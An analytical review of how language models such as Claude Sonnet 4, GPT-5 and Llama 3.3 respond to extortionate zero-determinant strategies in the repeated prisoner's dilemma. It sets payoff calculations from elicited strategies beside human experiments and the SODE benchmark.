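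The forgiveness rates for the leading models rest on few observations. Claude Opus 4.6 faced 179 defections and forgave about eight. The 13 programs it played against in the prisoner's dilemma used fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play, and none was an extortioner.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds, although the prompt states how many rounds there are. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1 per cent in round nine to zero in round ten. An opponent can exploit last-round cooperation without retaliation, but only once per match.

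### The same model with a different prompt

Even a precise measurement of one model may not hold when the prompt is reworded. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in character. They wrote the same description of the character's strategic attitude in three formats: plain, descriptive and tabular. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the plain version and 23.0 per cent with the descriptive one.

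The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of the prompt when copies of the same model played each other.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the log | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

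The format of the log mattered much less than the format of the character description, and had a statistically significant effect only for GPT-5.2. The comparison covers tables, narratives and summaries of the same events, so it does not conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a *longer* log can sharply reduce cooperation.

For three of the four models, changing the character description from plain to descriptive had a larger effect in games between two copies than against fixed programs. With GPT-5.2, the average effect against four programs was 27 points. The effect was probably larger between copies because a small change in one player's willingness to cooperate changes the other's replies, which then influence the first player. The programs included a constant cooperator, a constant defector and a random player, none of which respond to their opponent's moves. An extortioner does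 respond, so testing a model against unresponsive programs could understate how much the prompt matters when the model faces extortion.

### Can a model work out its opponent's rule?

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify a player's rule from a log of 100 to 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The prompt described 19 possible players. Sixteen chose their moves with fixed frequencies, such as half rock and half paper, and the other three reacted to the opponent's last move, for instance by copying it.

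All seven models did worse on average at identifying the reactive players, and the difference was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5. Longer logs did not help and often made the results worse. The logs contained enough information to identify the players, because a simple statistical program that compared each candidate with the log identified every one correctly.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked models to infer the players' strategies and continue the game. In 42 per cent of the 282 cases where a model inferred the wrong strategy, the overall frequencies of the moves still matched the true player's almost exactly. Gemini made a similar mistake about generous tit-for-tat when it counted the defections without connecting them to its own moves.

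An extortioner should be harder to identify than these reactive players, because its reactions are partly random and a model facing one would not normally have a list of possible strategies. But a model needn't identify the exact rule to respond well. It might only need to detect that its opponent cooperates more often after the model cooperates.

### Why forgiving a random player is different

Two opponents each cooperate in 7 out of 11 rounds when they play a model that always cooperates. One chooses its moves at random, and the other is Press and Dyson's extortioner with χ = 3. The table gives the long-run averages if the model keeps cooperating and if it switches to always defecting.

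| The model's play | Against the random player (model's score, opponent's) | Against the extortioner (model's score, opponent's) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91, 3.73 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| Always defects | 3.55, 0.36 | 1, 1 |

As long as the model cooperates, the random player and the fixed extortioner take the same amount from it. But its best reply is to defect against the random player and cooperate with the extortioner, so forgiveness helps it only against the extortioner.

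The only difference between the two logs would be that the extortioner's defections come in longer runs. It defects again after 73 per cent of its defections, compared with 36 per cent for the random player. A model that responded only to how often its opponent defects would treat the two alike. In Fontana and colleagues' games, Llama 2 switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating as the random opponent's cooperation rate rose from 60 to 70 per cent. The extortioner's rate of 64 per cent falls within that range, so those results don't support a firm prediction even if Llama 2 responded only to frequency.

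Some of the programs in the later studies, such as tit-for-tat, react to the model's moves. But a model can stop tit-for-tat from defecting by cooperating steadily, whereas the extortioner still defects in 36 per cent of rounds however cooperative the model is. A model that forgives tit-for-tat might tolerate the extortioner's defections or retaliate, and only trials with extortionate programs can test which it does.

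## Strategies elicited directly: what an extortioner would earn from each model

Studies of observed play show only how a model treated the opponents it met. Knowing the model's full rule for choosing moves lets researchers calculate its score against any opponent, including an extortioner it has never faced. Pal and colleagues obtained such rules in January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, using about 40,000 calls in all. They didn't test an extortioner, but their counts are enough to work out what one would earn.

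### The five strategies

The researchers' basic experiment used neutral labels, a one-round log, and a prompt with no mention that the game might end. The table gives the share of the 50 trials in which each model cooperated in each situation.

| Model | Opening | After both cooperated | After the opponent exploited it | After it exploited the opponent | After both defected | Closest known strategy |
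|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay lose-shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat, roughly |

Every model cooperated in all 50 trials after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated immediately after the opponent exploited it. The models differed mostly in how often they returned to cooperation after it broke down. Claude and GPT-5 always cooperated after a round of mutual defection, and GPT-4o never did.

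Most of the models cooperate because the game is repeated. When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, and Gemini cooperated 8 times in 50. Llama still cooperated every time, so an opponent could earn 5 points against it just by defecting.

Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies are partners in an endless game, so no opponent can average more than 3 against any of them. They only had to check each strategy against the 32 memory-one opponents whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, because no other opponent can do better than the best of these.

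With 50 trials per situation, some of these classifications are uncertain. A count of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. If Claude forgave exploitation 7 per cent of the time, a constant defector would average 3.07 and Claude would not be a partner. Llama forgave exploitation in 13 of 50 trials and would have failed the partner conditions with 18.

### An extortioner against Claude Sonnet 4

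In this example, Press and Dyson's extortioner, with χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, plays against Claude. Claude plays Forgiver, so it defects only after the extortioner has exploited it. Each outcome below lists the extortioner's move first.

| This round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Claude's chance of cooperating next | Possible next rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | 1 | CC (11/13), DC (2/13) |
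| CD | 1/2 | 1 | CC (1/2), DC (1/2) |
| DC | 7/26 | 0 | CD (7/26), DD (19/26) |
| DD | 0 | 1 | DC (1) |

In the long run, each outcome's share of the rounds must equal the share that flows into it from the round before:

V_CC = (11/13)·V_CC + (1/2)·V_CD

V_CD = (7/26)·V_DC

V_DD = (19/26)·V_DC

To avoid fractions, let DC occur 104 times. Then CD occurs 28 times and DD 76 times. The first equation gives (2/13)·V_CC = 14, so CC occurs 91 times, for a total of 299 rounds. As a check, the flow into DC is 14 from CC, 14 from CD and 76 from DD, which adds up to 104.

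Over those 299 rounds the scores are

extortioner: 3 × 91 + 0 × 28 + 5 × 104 + 1 × 76 = 869, or 2.91 per round

Claude: 3 × 91 + 5 × 28 + 0 × 104 + 1 × 76 = 489, or 1.64 per round

The surpluses are 570 and 190 points, exactly 3 to 1.

The extortioner does so well because Claude punishes for only one round. After exploiting Claude, the extortioner usually defects again, so both get 1 point. Claude then returns to cooperation, but the extortioner always defects after mutual defection, so it exploits Claude again. They leave this loop only when the extortioner cooperates while Claude is punishing it. Mutual cooperation then has an even chance of resuming, and if it does, it lasts 6.5 rounds on average.

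The lemma behind the short proof gives a quick way to check the result. For Forgiver, it reduces to

opponent's average = 3 − (share of rounds in which Forgiver defects and the opponent cooperates)

Here that share is 28/299, or about 0.09. An opponent who defects whenever Forgiver defects averages exactly 3. The extortioner averages less than 3 only because it sometimes cooperates while Claude is punishing it.

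The choice of φ also affects these scores, but not the ratio of the surpluses. With the largest possible φ, 1/13, the extortioner averages 2.73 and Claude 1.58. As φ approaches zero, their averages approach 3 and 1.67.

Claude's strategy gives the extortioner no reason to moderate its demand, so it is not "unbending" in Chen and Fu's terms. With φ at the midpoint of its range, increasing χ from 2 to 10 raises the extortioner's average from 2.90 to 2.93 and cuts Claude's from 1.95 to 1.19.

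### The scores against all five models

The same calculation for the other models gives the following long-run averages, with the opponent's score first.

| Model | Against steady cooperation | Against the χ = 3 extortioner | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 / 3 | 2.91 / 1.64 | 3 / 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 / 3 | 2.83 / 1.61 | 2.72 / 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 3 / 3 | 2.76 / 1.59 | 3 / 0.50 |
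| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 / 3 | 1.90 / 1.30 | 2.18 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| A player who always cooperates | 3 / 3 | 3.73 / 1.91 | 5 / 0 |

The extortioner gets the larger share from four of the five models, but it always earns less than the 3 points per round it could have had by cooperating. It falls short by only 0.09 points against Claude and by 2 against GPT-4o. The models lose much more. Claude's average falls by 1.36 points, so an opponent who wanted to hurt Claude could do so with almost no loss to itself.

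An opponent earns at least as much from constant defection as from extortion against every model except Llama. With fixed weights and only one remembered round, these models can't learn to comply, so the extortioner gets little in return for cooperating. The clearest case is Gemini, which cooperates only 2 per cent of the time after a round in which it defected and the extortioner cooperated. Extortion does slightly better than defection against Llama because Llama is slower than Claude to cooperate after mutual defection. A constant defector is stuck in mutual defection until the model cooperates.

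The models would do better against constant defection by defecting, which would earn them 1 point per round. Against the extortioner, they would do better by always cooperating. Claude would gain 0.27 points per round by dropping its one-round punishments, but this would also raise the extortioner's average above 3.

GPT-4o's scores are for the infinitely repeated game. In a 100-round match that opens with mutual cooperation, the extortioner would average about 1.16 and GPT-4o about 1.14, because cooperation lasts several rounds before the first defection ends it permanently.

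### Forgiver's limit depends on the payoffs

A constant defector averages exactly 3 against Forgiver because the usual payoffs happen to satisfy T + P = 2R. If T + P were greater than 2R, constant defection would score higher than cooperation.

Pal and colleagues also ran a series of games that varied x, the number of points a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating. Each player got 10 points if both cooperated and x points if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got 0. A constant defector averages 5 + x against Forgiver, which is more than the 10 points from mutual cooperation when x is above 5. Claude played Forgiver for every x from 0 to 9. At x = 9, a constant defector would average 14 points and Claude 4.5.

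The other models responded more to x. As x rose, Gemini opened with defection more often, and at high values it cooperated in later rounds only after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 became less likely to return to cooperation, though not always steadily. Llama's likelihood of cooperating after being exploited rose and fell without a clear pattern.

Among these five models, Forgiver did well only when there was little to gain by exploiting it. Pal and colleagues calculated the results of 15 tournaments between the inferred strategies and wrote that Claude won 12 of them, but their detailed tables show Claude first, alone or tied, in only seven. With the usual payoffs and the basic prompt, nearly all the pairs cooperated throughout, so GPT-5 finished first by only 0.0001 points, with Claude second. At x = 9, Gemini came first and Claude last. When those two played each other, Gemini averaged 13.6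 points and Claude 5.0.

### When the game may end

With a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies remain Nash equilibria. Claude's does not, because a defector collects its 5 points before Claude punishes it, and the game may end in between. Over an expected 100 rounds, a constant defector scores about 301 points against Forgiver, compared with 300 for steady cooperation. With a 50 per cent chance of ending, the totals are 7.3 and 6.

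Pal and colleagues estimated how common such opponents are by drawing a million memory-one strategies at random. With a 1 per cent chance of the game ending, about 2 per cent earned more against Claude's strategy than that strategy earned against a copy of itself. With a 20 per cent chance, about half did.

These figures apply the strategies from the basic prompt to a game that might end. When the researchers also told the models the chance of ending, Claude still played Forgiver, even at 50 per cent. At a stated chance of 1 per cent, Llama stopped forgiving and played grim trigger, which lowers the extortioner's calculated long-run average against it from 2.83 to 1. As the chance of ending rose, GPT-5 generally cooperated less often after exploiting the opponent or after mutual defection.

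GPT-4o moved in the opposite direction. It never cooperated after mutual defection in the basic experiment, but it sometimes did once the prompt mentioned a 1 per cent chance of the game ending. The paper reports that it cooperated 34 per cent of the time in one table and 82 per cent in another. The extortioner would average about 1.8 at the lower rate and 2.3 at the higher one. Gemini's counts also differ between the tables, but in both it opened with cooperation less often as the chance of ending rose.

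The same line in the prompt therefore makes Llama harder to extort and GPT-4o easier. An experimenter who tested only one version of the prompt could reach the wrong conclusion about which model is more vulnerable.

### Two remembered rounds

Pal and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with a log of the last two rounds. This gives 21 situations: the opening round, four for the second round and sixteen for later rounds. The table shows the calculated long-run average scores, again with the opponent's first.

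| Model | Extortioner, one-round log | Extortioner, two-round log | Constant defector, one-round log | Constant defector, two-round log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.91 / 1.64 | 2.52 / 1.51 | 3 / 0.50 | 2.33 / 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.83 / 1.61 | 3.35 / 1.78 | 2.72 / 0.57 | 3.67 / 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 2.76 / 1.59 | 2.36 / 1.45 | 3 / 0.50 | 2.33 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 / 1.30 | 1 / 1 | 2.18 / 0.70 | 1 / 1 |
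| GPT-4o | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Claude becomes safer because it now punishes a defection for two rounds instead of one. A constant defector gets 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on, which averages well below 3. The strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 are all partners.

Llama becomes much easier to exploit. After mutual defection it always cooperates, and if the opponent defects on that move, it cooperates once more before defecting. A constant defector therefore earns 5, 5, 1, 5, 5, 1 and so on. Llama is the only one of the five models against which the extortioner earns more than it would from mutual cooperation, and a constant defector earns even more.

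Gemini's two-round strategy isn't a partner either, but it isn't lenient. It opened with defection in 5 of 50 trials, and it almost never restores cooperation after the first few rounds of defection. Two copies of it can therefore get stuck in mutual defection at 1 point each.

### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues also tested nine versions of the basic prompt, each with one added sentence about the model's goal. Four of the sentences were competitive, four were cooperative and one, "Play like a pro", was neutral. The table gives the calculated long-run average payoff of a constant defector. A value above 3 means that a player earns more by exploiting the model than by cooperating with it.

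| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| "Think about winning" | 1 | 1.15 | 1 | 2.10 | 1 |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.73 | 1 |
| "Play like a pro" | 3 | 1.97 | 1.43 | 2.98 | 1 |
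| None | 3 | 2.18 | 1 | 3 | 2.72 |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 3 | 4.85 | 3.06 | 3.02 | 3 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 3 | 4.33 | 3.70 | 3 | 3 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 5 | 3.04 | 5 | 3.86 | 3.08 |
| "Be a saint" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The cooperative sentences raise the defector's average above 3 in 14 of 20 cases, and the other prompts never do. "Be a saint" turns every model except Llama into an unconditional cooperator. Against those four models, the extortioner would average 3.73, but a constant defector would get the full 5.

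Asking the models not to exploit removes the limit in all five, although the request concerns only their own conduct. Asking them to think about fairness would lead to especially unequal payoffs for Gemini, which then forgives exploitation in 48 of 50 trials. A constant defector would average 4.85 against Gemini's 0.04.

If a model otherwise plays Forgiver, a constant defector can earn an average payoff above 3 whenever the model's rate of forgiving exploitation is above zero. The extortioner needs a forgiveness rate of about 12 per cent to do the same, and it always earns less than the constant defector. A prompt that makes a model more generous therefore mainly exposes it to simple defection, which requires no knowledge of ZD strategies.

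The competitive sentences protect against extortion, but they can also prevent cooperation. When told to get more points than the other agent, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o always defected, so they would earn only 1 point per round against their own copies. Llama kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and it came first in that tournament because it earned 3 points per round against its own copy.

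### From one remembered round to a full log

If a script shows a model only the previous round, a real match produces the same prompts as the basic experiment. The calculated scores should then predict the model's play well, provided its answers stay as consistent as they were in the trials. To make answers as repeatable as possible, Pal and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for every model except GPT-5. The probabilities might differ at ordinary settings.

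Predictions for a match with a full log are much less reliable. When Llama 3.3 remembered only one round, it cooperated at least 98 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, compared with 14.3 per cent when it saw the full log in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. That experiment also stated the number of rounds, used a temperature of 1 and combined several kinds of game, so the longer log may not be the main cause of the difference.

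Liu and colleagues found that two copies of Llama 3.3 cooperated in at least 99.9 per cent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, whether they saw one past round or 80. This fits the elicited strategy, but it would also fit grim trigger, because the copies defected too rarely to show much about how they respond to defection.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also change its play. Pal and colleagues told the models to give only their choice, but Liu and colleagues compared play with and without written reasoning in four games. Reasoning affected Llama 3.3 most in one game, where its cooperation when given a log of 80 rounds fell from 100 per cent without reasoning to 6.9 per cent with it.

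No single correction for log length works for every model. Fontana and colleagues found that log length strongly affected how much Llama 2 cooperated but made no difference for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

The five models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may play differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model in Claude Sonnet 4's line, cooperated after only 4.1 per cent of its opponents' defections in Affonso's games. A player using Forgiver would cooperate after half of a constant defector's moves. If Sonnet 4.6's rate held both after it was exploited and after mutual defection, a constant defector would average about 1.16 against it, compared with 3 against the strategy elicited from Sonnet 4.

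## Controlled experiments: people and language models against the same extortionate programs

Researchers can calculate what an extortioner would earn from a player who follows a known rule, but they need actual matches to see how a player responds. They ran such matches with people long before they tried language models. In 2013, German students played against four ZD programs. Five small language models later played against the same four, which allows a rough comparison between the students and the models.

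### Sixty students against four programs

For their 2014 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues recruited 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs. They earned 50, 30, 10 or 0 cents per round, at 10 cents for each of the usual points, plus €10 for taking part. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. According to McAvoy and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, the students were told only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds".

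| Program | Opening move | p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD | Factor χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | Defect | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 3 |
| Mild extortion | Defect | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 1.5 |
| Mild generosity | Cooperate | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 1.5 |
| Strong generosity | Cooperate | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 3 |

The strong extortioner enforces the same relation as Press and Dyson's example with χ = 3, but sets φ to its largest value, 1/13. The extortion formula then gives p_CC = 1 − 4/13 = 0.692, p_CD = 1 − 13/13 = 0 and p_DC = 7/13 = 0.538.

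With φ at its maximum, neither extortionate program ever cooperates in the round after its opponent defects, which is a simple pattern for an attentive opponent to notice. The programs also can't score lower than their opponent over a match. They defect in the first round, start cooperating only after a round in which they exploited the opponent, and return to defecting as soon as the opponent exploits them, so the opponent can never exploit them more often than they exploit the opponent.

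The students would have earned the most against each of the four programs by cooperating in every round. If they had done so, the strong extortioner would have averaged about 3.7 points per round and the mild one 3.3, compared with 3 for the generous programs. The actual averages, converted from euros to points, were very different.

| Program | Students | Program's average | Students' average | Program's average against full cooperation |
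|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 1.92 | 1.3 | 3.73 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 2.08 | 1.7 | 3.31 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 2.35 | 2.6 | 3.00 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 2.37 | 2.8 | 3.00 |

(The students' averages against the strong programs follow from their total earnings. Those against the mild programs are estimates from the enforced relation.)

The results were close to the theorem's prediction. The strong extortioner's surplus was about 0.92 points and its opponents' about 0.28, a ratio of a little over 3. But the extortioners earned far less than the 3 points that mutual cooperation gives. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortioners.

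Extortion did badly because the students withheld cooperation. They cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent against the generous ones. Their cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten, while the rise against the extortionate programs, from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, was not statistically significant. A third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one student in thirty facing a generous program.

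Students lost money by withholding cooperation. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 0.11 points less per round and reduced the program's payoff by 0.29 points. Hilbe and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people pay to punish others, where the ratio of the punisher's loss to the offender's is typically similar.

### Did the students refuse, or only reciprocate?

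A player can fail to cooperate with an extortioner because they object to the terms or because they haven't worked out that cooperating would earn them more points. Hilbe and colleagues argue that slow learning can't be the whole explanation, since the generous programs were just as random and offered similar incentives. The incentive to cooperate was slightly larger against the extortioners. Switching from constant defection to full cooperation gains a calculated 0.91 points per round against strong extortion and 0.77 against strong generosity, compared with 1.54 against mild extortion and 1.43 against mild generosity.

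More than half of the students said in a questionnaire afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. The choice that earned a student the most led to equal scores with a generous program, but to the largest absolute gap between scores with an extortioner. A student who cared about both earnings and equality therefore had to give up some of one when playing an extortioner.

A simpler possibility is that the students cooperated less with the extortioners mostly out of a habit of reciprocating. Overall, they cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. By calculation, a player who applied these two rates to all four programs, without forming any view of them, would cooperate in about 37 per cent of rounds against the extortioners and 63 per cent against the generous programs, which is close to what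 the students did. The extortioners defect often, a reciprocator answers with defection, and neither extortionate program will then be the first to cooperate again.

This calculation shows that a player can look selective about partners while following the same rule with everyone, which matters for interpreting the results from language models. But it uses averages, and individual students varied widely. It also doesn't rule out fairness as a motive, because a wish for fairness may be what makes people reciprocate.

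### Long games against a known computer

A later experiment at Zhejiang University in China tested whether the students in Germany had lacked time or had reacted to an opponent they believed was a person. It used the strong extortioner and the strong generous program with 256 students, 32 in each of eight groups. The experimenters varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they were playing a fixed computer program. They also gave the students pen and paper to record moves and scores.

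Among students who did not know they were playing a computer, the generous program again earned more than the extortionate one, and its lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60. Among students who knew, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds. The extortionate program earned more only when students knew and played 500 rounds.

| 500 rounds, students knew about the computer | Extortionate program | Generous program |
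|---|---|---|
| Program's average | 2.94 | 2.26 |
| Students' average (from the enforced relation) | 1.65 | 2.75 |
| Students' cooperation, all rounds | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| Students' cooperation, first 100 rounds | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Students' cooperation, last 100 rounds | 75.7% | 71.6% |

The extortioner's average over the whole game was slightly below the cooperative payoff of 3, but it finished above 3 in half of the 32 matches. In the last 60 rounds it averaged 3.13, which is statistically significantly higher than the cooperative payoff. This is the clearest case of people behaving like Press and Dyson's evolutionary player. They accepted an unequal split and cooperated more as the game went on, raising the extortioner's payoff.

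Knowing that the opponent was a computer may have affected the students in two ways. People may not demand fairness from a machine, and the students who knew did cooperate more often after the program had defected. They also knew that the program was fixed, so they had no reason to hope that refusing to cooperate would bring better terms. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same sentence in the instructions conveyed both facts. A group that believed it was facing a *person* with a fixed strategy would have helped, and the experimenters raise this as an open question.

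Even under these conditions, some students never became more cooperative. They may not have understood that cooperating more would increase their payoff, or they may have understood this and still chosen not to do it.

### When people do the extorting

A program can't respond to punishment, but a real extortioner would probably have given in, according to the Max Planck Society's summary of the German experiment, *Extortioners are only temporarily successful*. Becks and Milinski (2019) tested this in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, with 51 pairs of students who played each other for 49 rounds.

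Every player could earn an extra €5 if their pair's earnings were high enough. In 15 pairs, players got no reward for finishing ahead of their partner. In another 18, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10 per cent ahead, and both players knew who was eligible. In the remaining 18, either player could win the bonus. The bonus was more than players in the bonus games earned on average from the 49 rounds themselves, which was about €9.

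Players cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds without the €10 bonus and 35 per cent with it. Becks and Milinski identified 19 players in the bonus games whose results resembled extortion. These players did not become more cooperative when their partners defected in protest. In the games where only one player could win the bonus, they became less likely to return their partner's cooperation as the game went on. They earned less from the game itself than players in the more generous pairs without the bonus, but the €10 more than made up the difference.

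Becks and Milinski chose these 19 players because they had finished at least 10 per cent ahead and their partners had not lost out by cooperating more, so part of the result follows from the selection. They acknowledge that the behaviour was not strictly extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, but the finding that punishment failed to change it doesn't depend on that label. When a player gets a prize for being ahead, a partner who refuses to cooperate may lower both scores without threatening the prize.

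Power over the other player has a similar effect. In a 2016 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues let one player in each group replace a co-player. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for the players who had this power but did not extort. The extortioners' co-players earned 16.1, and if they resisted, they risked being replaced as well as losing a few points.

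Without such an advantage, extortion by people often fails. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to take more than their partners but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

### The same programs against five language models

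Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran the four programs from the German experiment against language models as part of *SODE* (Social Dynamics Evaluation), a set of tests that also covers reputation and behaviour in groups. This appears to be the only published trial of ZD programs against language models.

The experiment used five small models with openly available weights and 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Two of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, were instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests and which usually answer directly. The other three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think from the Allen Institute for AI, and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1.

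Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each program. The prompt gave the usual payoffs, called the moves C and D, and included a log of all earlier moves in the match. It also instructed the model to maximise its total score and specified that the game would last exactly 30 rounds, whereas the German students did not know how long their game would last.

A thirty-round game is short enough to affect how the surplus is split. With φ = 1/13, the extortioner's expected surplus can differ from three times the model's by up to 13/30, or 0.43 points per round. This difference favours the extortioner because it opens with defection. By calculation, a model that always cooperated would average 1.83 points per round and the extortioner 3.78, so the ratio of their surpluses would be 3.3 rather than 3.

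Against constant cooperation, the calculated standard deviation of the difference is about 1.1 points for a single match and 0.16 for the average of 50 matches.

### Two measures of reciprocity

Jung and colleagues report two numbers for each model. What they call regime discrimination ("partner gap" in the table below) is the model's cooperation rate against the two generous programs minus its rate against the two extortionate ones. The "drop after exploitation" is the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after the program exploited it.

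The last three rows, calculated for comparison, show what three simple strategies would score in the same test.

| Player | Partner gap | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek's 7B model | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.89 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 0.50 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |

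Qwen3 and DeepSeek's model cooperated much more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, and they usually became less cooperative after a program exploited them. The other three models cooperated about equally with both kinds, though Llama cooperated slightly more with the extortioners. Jung and colleagues average the results by model type, which gives a partner gap of 0.29 for the reasoning models and −0.03 for the instruction-tuned models. But Olmo is also a reasoning model, and its gap is smaller than Gemma's, so the difference between the types comes from two of the five models.

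A model can have a large partner gap without having identified an extortioner. Tit-for-tat would score 0.89, although it follows the same rule against every opponent. It cooperates less with extortioners only because they defect more. A habit of reciprocating could similarly account for most of the gap among the German students.

Readers also cannot work out from the two numbers together how much an extortioner earned. Forgiver, the strategy that Claude Sonnet 4 followed when it could see only the previous round, would score 0.50 and 1, close to Qwen3's result. But the strong extortioner would average 2.73 points per round against Forgiver, whereas Qwen3's matches against extortioners clustered near mutual defection, at about 1 point per round for each player. Forgiver cooperates in half of the rounds against an extortioner and in all of them against a generous program, a gap of 0.50. A model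 that cooperated in 5 per cent and 55 per cent of rounds respectively would have the same gap.

### What "passive compliance" means here

Jung and colleagues say the instruction-tuned models show "passive compliance", a reluctance to retaliate that leaves them open to exploitation. This is different from learned compliance in Press and Dyson's sense. Neither measure could detect learned compliance, because neither tracks whether a model's cooperation or score rose during a match.

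Llama doesn't look like a trusting cooperator either. Its cooperation rate was 28 percentage points lower after mutual cooperation than after the program exploited it. Since the higher rate can't exceed 100 per cent, Llama must have defected after at least 28 per cent of the rounds in which both had cooperated. As well as failing to punish exploitation, it didn't sustain mutual cooperation. Its tendency to cooperate more after being exploited may explain why it cooperated more with the extortioners, which exploited it in more rounds.

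Results from another part of SODE make the label harder to apply to the two models as a pair. In a few single-round games against strangers they had no information about, the instruction-tuned models cooperated only 20 per cent of the time and the reasoning models 60 per cent.

Neither extortionate program can finish a match behind, so any model that did not tie had to score less than its opponent. Jung and colleagues nevertheless cite the fact that the instruction-tuned models often scored less than the extortioners as further evidence of vulnerability. Against the strong extortioner, a model would earn 1.83 points per round by always cooperating and only 1 by always defecting.

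A model that retaliates enough to hold both players to a payoff of 1 denies the extortioner its profit. But if the model was told to maximise its total score against a fixed program, it has done badly. Jung and colleagues note that both sides lose and call the reasoning models' results a coordination failure.

It is not known whether either instruction-tuned model let an extortioner earn more than the cooperative payoff. Jung and colleagues show the scores only as points on a graph and do not list the averages or the cooperation rates against each program.

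### Why the reasoning models defected

In its written reasoning, Qwen3 made the mistake of comparing only the points each move would earn in the current round. In the third round of one match, it called the chance that the opponent would cooperate *p* and calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1. It chose to defect because 4p + 1 is always larger. In the fourteenth round of a match, it estimated from the log that p was about 0.5, which made defection worth 3 points and cooperation 1.5.

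The arithmetic is correct for a single round. It would also be correct for a whole match against an opponent that moved at random, because the model's moves would not affect p. But the strong extortioner's p depends on the model's previous move. It is 0.69 or 0.54 after the model cooperates and zero after the model defects. In the long run, a model that acts on Qwen3's calculation makes p zero and earns 1 point per round.

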